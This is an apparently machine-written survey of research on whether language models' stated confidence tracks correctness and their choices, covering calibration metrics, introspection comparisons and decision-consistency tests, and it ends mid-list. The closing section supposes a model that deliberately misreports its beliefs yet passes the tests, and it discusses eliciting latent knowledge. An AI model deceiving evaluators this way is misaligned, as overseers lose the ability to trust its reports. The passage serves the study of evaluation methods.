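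The same check works for choices. Cacioli also had 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, keep or withdraw their answers to 452 two-option questions, and 15 passed. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, although its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769, so each format needs its own check. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 errors are too few to establish that $L$ is above 0.90. Establishing that would take 35 errors if the model kept all of them, or 139 if it kept 95%.

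Software errors can create a flat or inverted confidence pattern that isn't in the model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the software recorded the refusals as confident errors. As a result, an earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that R1 was more confident when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, the software found no confidence rating in 980 of 1,500 answers and filled in 50% for each. Cacioli corrected both faults. Cacioli also withdrew a claim that the screen predicts how well a model's confidence filters out errors, because the supporting test had used the same responses on both sides of the comparison.

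Asking for confidence can also make answers less accurate. When Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten labels in the study of small models, accuracy fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt told models to classify "the answer above" but didn't ask them to give one, which probably explains much of the fall. Comparing accuracy with and without the request for confidence would reveal this kind of fault.

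### Training a model to use more of the scale

A model that gives nearly every answer the same confidence rating may still have information about its accuracy. On 1,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B put 97.7% of its ratings at the top of the scale, and these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its first token had an AUROC of 0.701. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train the model to express more of this information in its stated confidence. Gemma answered 2,000 other questions ten times each and was then trained on examples whose stated confidence ranged from 5% when no answers were right to 95% when all ten were.

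Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most frequent answer was right. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the plan called for stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which the model had got wrong every time. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, and a model can fit such examples by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not planned. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501. The trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the filter caused the first failure, but weaker evidence that the method is usable, because the result comes from one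 training run on one model, accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, and AUROC on MMLU rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Counting right answers also requires an answer key, so the model didn't learn from its own consistency alone.

### Repeating and rewording the request

Repeating a test is worthwhile even when the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, is zero, because the answers can still vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists small numerical differences and unannounced model updates among the causes. Repeats can also make a model look more consistent than it is, if the provider returns a stored reply instead of running the model again.

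When rewording a request for the model's confidence, the tester should keep the model's answer fixed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded the questions themselves for 13 models, and in the worst cases more than 23% of answers switched between right and wrong. A tester who rewords both the question and the request for confidence may therefore be comparing confidence in two different answers.

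Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem in their rewording test. One new request paraphrased the original after-the-fact question, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1.

| Model and new wording | Average change (0–1 scale) | Answers that crossed an 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, paraphrase | 0.084 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash, reversed | 0.043 | 4 of 99 |
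| Claude Sonnet 5, paraphrase | 0.053 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reversed | 0.066 | 6 of 99 |

Discrimination also changed, but not in a consistent direction. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two new wordings lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

The study did not repeat the original request unchanged to measure how much the answers vary without rewording. If rewording moves 6% of answers across a cut-off and plain repetition moves 5%, the wording hardly matters. DeepSeek ran at temperature zero, so the wording probably caused most of its changes. Sonnet's provider didn't allow the researchers to set a temperature, so some of its changes may be ordinary variation.

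Other studies suggest that light rewording preserves the general level and order of the ratings better than their exact values. In *Look It Up* (2025), ratings from two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that all five of its models stayed overconfident under a new wording. But with one paraphrase, the software could read almost none of Mistral 7B's replies on three of five datasets, so a tester should report the share of unreadable replies for each wording. Larger changes to the format are riskier than light rewording. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence expressed as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing, and concluded that stated confidence isn't a stable property of a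 model across formats.

### How much 99 questions can show

The main result in the Meyer study concerns the rating each model gave along with its answer. That rating had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. The rewording test used a different rating, the one from the second request, so the study doesn't show how stable the rating given with the answer is.

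DeepSeek made nine errors, so each one determines a ninth of its AUROC. The gap between 0.956 and 0.765 equals the effect of moving 1.7 errors from below every right answer to above every right answer. Sonnet made eight errors, and its gap equals the effect of moving 1.2 of them.

The four DeepSeek errors with full agreement could at best tie with the right answers, for half a win each, so the highest AUROC that agreement could have reached is

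$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5}{9} \approx 0.78.$$

The actual value of 0.765 is close to this limit. More samples would help only if they showed some disagreement on those four questions.

AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 are too far above 0.5 to be chance, even with so few errors, so the study supports the claim that these two models' stated confidence helps predict whether their trivia answers are correct. It is weak evidence that stated confidence beats agreement in general, especially because Zhang and colleagues found that which of the two worked better varied by model.

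### Errors in the answer key

The automatic scoring in the Meyer study marked 14 DeepSeek answers and 12 Sonnet answers wrong, but four of the DeepSeek answers and three of the Sonnet answers were right. The researchers also dropped a question that both models had been marked wrong on, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. About a third of the recorded errors were therefore not clear errors. Some were simple mismatches, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell".

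Such mistakes can change the conclusion about a measure. Suppose the four right answers that the scoring had marked wrong had ratings typical of DeepSeek's right answers. Each would rank below about half of the right answers, and the AUROC would have been about

$$\frac{9 \times 0.956 + 4 \times 0.5}{13} \approx 0.82.$$

An AI judge can introduce the same problem. In a separate test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek wrote 100 biographical claims and Sonnet judged them against Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers upheld only five. In the free-text part of Cacioli's test, which the revised analysis leaves out, 83 of 168 recorded errors were right answers in a different notation. Right answers marked wrong distort the results most when a model is usually right, because they can outnumber the real errors. A tester should check every answer marked wrong and a random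 sample of those marked right.

### Rewording a scenario

A scenario contains more details that could sway the model than a direct question does, so a tester has to decide which changes should affect the choice. The name of the currency, the order of the options and the surrounding story should make no difference. If the model values points linearly, multiplying all the payoffs by ten shouldn't change the choice either, because the decision threshold stays the same. But a cautious model could reasonably become more cautious at higher stakes.

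Invented money makes it easy to test whether currency affects a model's choices. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models that people preferred one made-up currency, Tanas, to another, Tenits. The models then chose between a safe amount of one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tanas or 10 Tenits. A model that takes a safe 5 Tanas gives up half the lottery's expected value, perhaps because it dislikes risk. If the same model refuses a safe 5 Tenits, dislike of risk can't fully explain its choices, so the currency must be affecting them.

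Other designs vary the person or the presentation. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) keeps the core risk of a gamble fixed while changing the player's wealth or occupation. Wealth could reasonably affect the highest price a player would pay, but occupation alone gives little reason for a change. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) turns three risky choices into 324 questions per model by varying the order of the options, whether they are framed as gains or losses, how the model learns the odds, and whether it is asked for an explanation. A design that needs fewer runs gives each question one randomly chosen version and runs only a small subset of the questions in every version.

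A measure fails the check if rewording the prompt changes more choices than repeating it unchanged does. For example, whether Gemma 3 27B abstained depended on which of 20 paraphrases it received. The tester should also include a change that ought to affect the choices, such as raising the penalty from 1 to 9, to catch a model that always makes the same choice.

### Comparing the model with another one

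A measure can be varied and repeatable and still reflect only how hard the question looks. Controlling for surface features, as Ackerman did in the Delegate Game, removes only the effects of features the tester recorded. Comparison with a second model is a broader control. If model B predicts which questions model A will answer correctly, and does so as accurately as A's own ratings, those ratings give no evidence that A has special access to its own state.

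Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison for 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of sentences that were almost identical except that only one was grammatical, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

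$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

For the second measure, $M$, they asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A can report on its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match model B's:

$$\text{corr}(M_A, D_A) > \text{corr}(M_A, D_B).$$

This should hold even when B is nearly identical to A. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so beating a very different B might show only that similar models give similar answers. The closest comparisons were between copies of one model trained from different random starting points.

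On grammar, Song and colleagues analysed the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. A model's replies did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched the probabilities of a near-copy or another model in the same family. The researchers also found no such advantage in word prediction, where the models chose the better continuation in four sets of 1,000 items, including nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The replies did carry information, since they matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones.

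Using near-copies makes the comparison fair but limits what it can detect. If A and B assign almost the same probabilities, no report could match A's much better than B's. On grammar, the correlations also never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. So although the comparison found no evidence of self-knowledge, it doesn't prove that there is none. The result also concerns language rather than confidence.

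Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the comparison to confidence. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of the two models would answer MMLU questions correctly. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well, and these figures don't show whether either model could tell which questions Llama would get right. Given the answers too, Qwen, the stronger model, predicted both models' success better than Llama did.

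Later work partly challenges the negative result. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from either its own internal activity or another model's activity on the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activity gave little or no consistent advantage. But the three main models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide a difference. On questions that exactly one of two models got right, a model's own activity predicted its success better in all nine factual comparisons. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

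The factual advantage is probably inflated. On those questions, B is right exactly when A is wrong, so any information about B's own success makes a classifier that predicts A's success from B's activity less accurate. An advantage still requires some information specific to one of the models, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information when asked how sure it is.

Reports about internal states have a similar problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. In one, Gemma 3 27B chose the right label out of three 48% of the time. A classifier given only basic representations of two words from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%, so the model's success in that experiment was not evidence that it had access to its own state.

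The most favourable recent evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But the other models came from different families, so the advantage may reflect similarity, a possibility that Song and colleagues controlled for in their own study. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that models may predict themselves better because they share their own learned concepts, without monitoring their own processing.

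The role of model size is disputed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes Song and colleagues' result as applying to some smaller models, but Song and colleagues found the same result among the largest models they tested. They acknowledge that closed models might do better.

How much this check matters depends on the claim. If ratings are used only to filter out wrong answers, it doesn't matter whether they come from self-knowledge, and another model may filter them better. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models, and its AUROC on MMLU was 0.265 higher than the AUROC of Llama 3 70B's own confidence. The check is essential for a claim that a model knows its own limits or tendencies, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-descriptions fit other models almost as well.

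### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one measure's AUROC of 0.75 is really better than another's 0.70. If ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the variance of an estimated AUROC is roughly

$$v\left(\frac{1}{n_R} + \frac{1}{n_W}\right),$$

where $n_R$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $v$ is about 0.067 at an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.058 at 0.75. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs a standard error of at most 0.05/2.8, or about 0.018. If each measure has its own set of questions, this requires

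$$(0.067 + 0.058)\left(\frac{1}{n_R} + \frac{1}{n_W}\right) \le 0.018^2.$$

The table shows the approximate number of questions. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROC estimates when both measures use the same questions.

| Model's accuracy | Separate questions, for each measure | Same questions for both measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 | 800 |
| 90% | 4,400 | 2,200 |

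The more accurate model needs more questions because it makes fewer errors. With 100 shared questions and ten errors, the 95% interval around the observed difference would extend about 0.16 in each direction, three times the difference the tester is looking for. Asking the same 100 questions again would reduce the random variation in each rating, but it wouldn't add new questions that the model could get wrong.

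## Testing whether reports and choices express the same belief

To compare a model's reports with its choices, a tester usually has to assume what the model's goal is. In the points games, for example, the tester assumes that the goal is a high average score. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that need no such assumption.

In one experiment, models read a patient's details and stated the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, each model read the same details and either diagnosed the disease, cleared the patient or deferred. Suppose a model states 70% and then clears the patient. It may be acting on a lower probability than it stated, or it may treat a false diagnosis as much worse than a missed one. It takes a pattern of decisions across many patients to distinguish these explanations.

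### Information in the choice that the report leaves out

The sufficiency test compares patients for whom the model stated the same probability. Suppose a model states a 70% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 60 of them and clears the other 40.

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Cleared | 40 | 19 | 47.5% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

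The report is perfectly calibrated, since 70 of the 100 patients are ill. But the patients the model diagnosed were ill far more often than those it cleared, so its choices contain information about the illness that the 70% leaves out. A model passes the test if, for a stated probability $p$ and a choice $a$,

$$P(\text{ill} \mid p, a) = P(\text{ill} \mid p).$$

This should hold whatever the model values. Let $u(a, \cdot)$ be the value it puts on taking action $a$ with an ill or a healthy patient. The expected value of the action is

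$$p\,u(a, \text{ill}) + (1-p)\,u(a, \text{healthy}).$$

The patient's details affect this sum only through $p$, so the model should be equally likely to diagnose any two patients with the same $p$. A cautious model might diagnose 90% of these patients and a reluctant one 10%, but in both cases the diagnosed patients should be ill as often as the undiagnosed ones. This holds even if the choices are partly random, because random errors are unrelated to who is ill.

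The test assumes that the model's values don't vary from patient to patient. Suppose a model sincerely reports a 70% chance of illness for each patient in two groups, an older group in which 80% are ill and a younger group in which 60% are. If it diagnoses older patients more readily because a missed illness would harm them more, it fails the test even though it reported what it believes. Yamin and colleagues reply that an outside observer can't distinguish a preference that correlates with illness from a belief about illness, so they count both as belief.

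They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real records, and the cases of children with fever or crying came from probability models built by an expert. Each task had 200 cases, and each model went through them five times. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test.

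To measure how badly the models failed, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the choice together. In the invented example, the average squared error from the 70% alone is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Adding the choice lowers it to 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.475 × 0.525, or about 0.176, a reduction of 16%. The table shows the percentage reductions they found.

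| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 11 | 5 | 30 | 15 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the choice added little except on heart disease. The 95% interval for the reduction was entirely above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. The finding that all 16 failed comes from a different statistic, which estimates how much information choice and illness share once the stated probability is known. Yamin and colleagues calculated it by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours, and obtained the intervals by resampling the data. Resampling creates duplicate cases, which can push such an estimate above zero. Shuffling the choices among patients with similar stated probabilities would show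 what value the estimate takes when there is no real link.

A model can also fail the test without withholding information. It may round, stating 70% for every belief between 65% and 75%, while its choices follow the unrounded belief. Rounding can't explain a difference as large as 85% against 47.5%, but it could explain some of the smaller failures. Variation between conversations could also cause failures. If a model states 80% for a patient on average but 70% when the tester asks, its decision in a separate conversation will tend to follow the 80%. The choice then adds information because one stated number is a noisy measurement. Averaging the stated probability over many conversations before the test would reduce this problem.

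### Choices that shift with the stated probability

A model that states random probabilities and makes random diagnoses passes the sufficiency test, because its choices are unrelated to who is ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

If the only options were to diagnose or clear, the share of patients diagnosed would have to rise. Deferring complicates this, because the tester doesn't know whether the model considers it more like a diagnosis or more like a clearance. Let $d_a = u(a, \text{ill}) - u(a, \text{healthy})$ be the extra value of an action when the patient is ill, and $q_a(p)$ the share of patients at stated probability $p$ for whom the model chooses that action. The sum

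$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must then never fall as $p$ rises. The researchers divided the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and searched for the values of $d_a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made the smallest increase between neighbouring groups as large as possible. They call this smallest increase the margin. A positive margin means that the choices shift steadily, while a negative one means that no set of values could explain them.

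The next example has three groups.

| Stated probability | Cleared | Deferred | Diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Middle | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 40% | 50% |

If clearing has a $d$ of 0 and diagnosing has a $d$ of 1, the best $d$ for deferring is 0.75. The sum then rises from 0.15 to 0.475 to 0.80, so the margin is 0.325. The share of deferrals rises and then falls, but the fall doesn't count against the model, because by the last group the model is replacing deferrals with diagnoses.

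Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, with intervals entirely above zero. Six, including all four models on diabetes, had intervals that contained zero. Some models may have made nearly the same choice for every diabetes patient, which would leave little change to measure. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, though its margin was only slightly negative, at −0.011.

The two tests detect different faults. On the crying cases, Llama had the largest margin of any combination, 0.266, but also the largest estimate of extra information in its choices. Its decisions followed its stated probabilities but also depended on information those probabilities didn't include.

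The monotonicity test assumes nothing about values, so it can't detect perverse ones. A model that diagnosed the patients it considered healthiest and cleared those it considered most ill would pass, as long as it did so consistently. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are the only ones that can be tested from reports and choices without assumptions about values. If a model meets both, its reports and choices could have come from a decision-maker who holds the stated beliefs and tends to choose what it values more.

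### Whether confidence measures correctness or commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how closely a model's confidence follows its choices with how closely it follows whether its answers are correct, which neither of the previous tests does. The model answered a question and, in a separate request, stated its confidence by choosing one of ten labels. Neither request mentioned abstaining. In a third request, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

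Kumaran calculated how well confidence predicted this decision and how well it predicted correctness, then took the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness, models without reasoning | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Median gap, models without reasoning | +0.13 | +0.02 |
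| Median gap, models with reasoning | +0.16 | −0.03 |

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of questions each, and four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode) on four sets each. In 15 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a question set, stated confidence predicted the decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness. The pattern was much the same when Kumaran removed the abstention prompt's warning that some questions had no correct answer.

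If stated confidence predicts a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, that gap alone doesn't show that it measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence in 100 answers and 90% in another 100, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 60 of the answers at 60% are right and 10 of those at 90% are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70. The gap is 0.30 even though the model's confidence is a calibrated estimate of correctness.

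Kumaran compares two accounts of a model's stated confidence. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct, and the model abstains when that estimate is low. In the second, stated confidence also reflects a willingness to stand by the answer that is unrelated to whether it is correct.

Kumaran used token probability as the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. For the models without reasoning, he fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from each stated confidence to get a remainder. If answers with a token probability of 80% typically get a stated confidence of 85%, an answer with a stated confidence of 95% has a remainder of +10 points. According to Kumaran, the remainder should predict nothing if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. It predicted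 the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. He concludes that stated confidence also contains a separate readiness to commit.

The analysis rules out less than that, because a model that misjudges its answers would leave the same remainder. Suppose two groups of answers both have a token probability of 70%, and 70% of each group are right. The model mistakenly believes that answers in one group are 90% likely to be right and those in the other 50%, and it abstains below 60%. Its stated confidence perfectly predicts whether it abstains but doesn't predict whether the answer is right. Yet the model honestly reports a belief about correctness and acts on it. The result does rule out noise that arises only when the model writes its confidence, since such noise wouldn't affect a decision made in a separate request.

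Gemma 4's internal activity gives further evidence of a shared source. Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, this activity predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC for abstaining was only 0.68, so most of this signal appeared with the answer. Kumaran also isolated a direction in the activity related to stated confidence but not to token probability. Shifting the activity along this direction towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. These results fit either a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that affects both the report and the decision.

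Token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in the models without reasoning. It was less useful in the reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four of the seven combinations Kumaran could compare. The reasoning may largely determine the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the final token reflects little of the earlier uncertainty.

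### Probabilities that contradict one another

A model's choices can agree with each of its reports even when the reports contradict one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered related questions in separate chats. The model gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. It also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% chance that it would close below $140, even though any price below $140 is also below $150.

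Someone who treated the election probabilities as fair prices would pay $1.05 for two contracts, exactly one of which pays $1, and would lose five cents whoever won. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Ordinary variation between chats could explain a five-point excess, so a tester should average several replies to each question before concluding that the model's beliefs conflict. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that, unlike calibration, such checks don't require knowing the outcomes. A tester can thus run them on forecasts that won't resolve for years.

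In 2026, Matta, Naphade and Zou introduced a set of such checks, called CoherenceBench, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*. They reported that models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper by the same researchers, shows where this figure comes from. The main experiments used one Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

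| Check | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the summed confidence in all the different answers to a question | 5.06 | 0 |
| Average difference between confidence in a two-step question and the product for its steps | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Two-step questions with higher confidence than their second step alone | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.56 | 0.83 |

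The 31% figure is for sampling agreement, not stated confidence. Stated confidence looks more consistent in two of the rows mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%, and multiplying such values gives another value close to 100%. Its main fault is that the confidences for different answers to the same question can add up to far more than 100%. If a model gives six different answers in repeated runs and states nearly 100% for each, the total is nearly 600%. Sampling agreement can't have this fault, because the shares of different answers always add up to 100%.

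The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a two-step question asks where the director of a certain film was born. The director is Jones, so the second step asks where Jones was born. The researchers reason that anyone who gets the full question right can also answer the second step, so a model should be at least as confident about the second step. But a model that wrongly believes Smith directed the film, and is sure Smith was born in Paris, will be confident about the full question and can be unsure where Jones was born without being inconsistent. Counting only the questions where the model names the right director would remove these cases. Chance also produces some apparent incoherence, because the researchers estimated agreement from 16 samples and counted any difference in the wrong direction.

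Matta and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for probabilities that would allow a Dutch book. It became more coherent than a model trained on the Brier score, including on types of question it had not been trained on. Such training could make a model's reports consistent with one another without making them more accurate. For example, a model that always gave a Democrat 10% and a non-Democrat 90% would be coherent whatever the evidence.

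A model's reports can also agree with its choices without agreeing with each other. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the probability a model stated equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning a further fact. If a model says that half of all patients exercise, and that 20% of those who exercise and 60% of those who don't are ill, it should give a patient whose habits it doesn't know a 40% chance of being ill. The language models usually departed from this rule much more than a statistical model fitted to the data did, and those that did well on the choice tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

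### Why studies disagree about acting on confidence

Some studies find that models' choices follow their confidence, and others find that they hardly do. The most direct evidence about the reasons comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, who changed how a decision was presented while keeping its best solution the same. One set of matching prompts used these three versions:

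- Act if the probability of the event is above 33%.
- Failing to act when the event occurs is twice as bad as acting when it doesn't.
- Acting is a bet that wins 2 if the event occurs and loses 1 otherwise.

The models made decisions about screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each field, they responded to 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. In all three versions of the decision, acting is better when the probability is above one third, but only the first version states this threshold.

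Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all its responses. For a belief $z$ and a threshold $\tau$ implied by the prompt, they modelled the chance of acting as

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,\big(\operatorname{logit} z - \operatorname{logit} \tau\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit} x = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

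Here $\beta$ measures how sharply the model's decisions change around the threshold, and $\alpha$ measures any general inclination to act. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, a model with a threshold of 33% has a 50% chance of acting when its belief is 23%.

For the most capable models, beliefs estimated from one type of response predicted the other type well. The estimates ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for chance. A formula fitted to two versions of the decision also predicted choices in the third. Predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, although their responses to different versions sometimes still seemed to depend on the same underlying belief. These models used the numbers in the prompt inconsistently, so their responses would look contradictory to a tester who assumed the correct threshold but partly consistent to one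 who fitted the threshold.

The table compares eight studies. "Left open" means that the tester made no assumption about what the model values.

| Study | Confidence and choice | Stakes | Threshold | Utility | Models | Did choices follow confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Separate | Fictional dollars | Market price given, stake to be computed | Assumed from prompt | 2024–2025 | Often not |
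| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Same reply | Fictional dollars | To be computed | Fitted | 2024–2025 | Nearly always, at the fitted threshold |
| Kumaran and colleagues, four phases | Separate | None | Given in the last phase | Fitted | 2024–2025 | Yes, but gradually and with a bias |
| Wang and colleagues | Same reply | Points | To be computed | Assumed | 2025 | Hardly |
| Zong and colleagues | Same reply | Points | To be computed | Assumed | 2024–2026 | Partly, but the size of the payoffs hardly mattered |
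| Yamin and colleagues | Separate | None | None | Left open | 2025 | Mostly |
| Kumaran | Separate | None | None | Left open | 2024–2026 | Yes, more closely than confidence followed correctness |
| Smolin and Wilder | Separate | Error costs or bets | Given or to be computed | Fitted | Weak to highly capable | Yes for the most capable |

The studies disagree largely because some use stricter criteria than others. Yamin and Kumaran check whether a model's choices shift with its confidence, which can happen whatever threshold the model uses. Wang and Pal check whether the model uses the correct threshold or places the correct bet. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, regardless of the penalty, passes the looser check but fails the stricter one.

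Fitting a utility function to a model's choices can hide a constant bias toward answering, but not a failure to respond to the payoffs. If the model answers whenever its confidence is at least 60%, when the correct threshold is 80%, a bias toward answering could explain the difference. But if the threshold is still 60% when the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 4 points to 100, no fixed set of values for the points explains both results.

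Smolin and Wilder used matched prompts to test two explanations directly, the presentation of the threshold and the capability of the model. Both matter, and presentation makes less difference to stronger models. But those decisions were about patients, players and experiments, while Wang's and Zong's were about the model's own answers, where a trained habit of answering can interfere. No study in the table has used the three versions of the prompt to test a current model on decisions about its own answers, so these results don't show that stronger models no longer have this habit.

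Weak stakes are an unlikely explanation, since penalties as high as 100 made little difference in Wang's and Zong's studies.

The effect of asking for the report and the choice separately is less clear. Zong's results for GPT-5 mini showed that asking for both together can change the choice. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's belief changes as it reasons, so a report and a choice from separate conversations could differ even if each matched the model's belief at the time. A direct test would collect the choice both with the report and separately, using the same model and questions.

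Wang and Kumaran both tested Gemini 3 Flash on *Humanity's Last Exam*, but Wang asked the model to answer and decide in one step, while Kumaran showed it a finished answer to keep or withhold. Running both prompts on the same questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

### What agreement can't prove

A model could misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests if it acts on the false reports. Suppose it can tell that 50 patients each have a 90% chance of illness and another 50 each have a 30% chance, but it states 60% for all of them and diagnoses a random half. Its reports are calibrated because about 60 of the 100 will be ill. It passes the sufficiency test because the patients it diagnoses are ill no more often than the others. If it does the same at every level of risk and diagnoses more patients as its stated probability rises, it also passes the monotonicity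 test.

A model that really can't distinguish the two groups would produce the same data. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent. Agreement is evidence that one set of probabilities describes both the model's reports and its choices, but those probabilities may leave out something the model knows.

Training a model to be honest runs into a related difficulty. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named it the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. It is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about facts that its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training on feedback can't guarantee this, under several assumptions:

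- The developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them.
- The system is not mistaken about what it observes.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable.
- Feedback depends on the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
- The system responds in the best possible way to the training objective under all the training conditions, and the training method has no preference among systems that do so.

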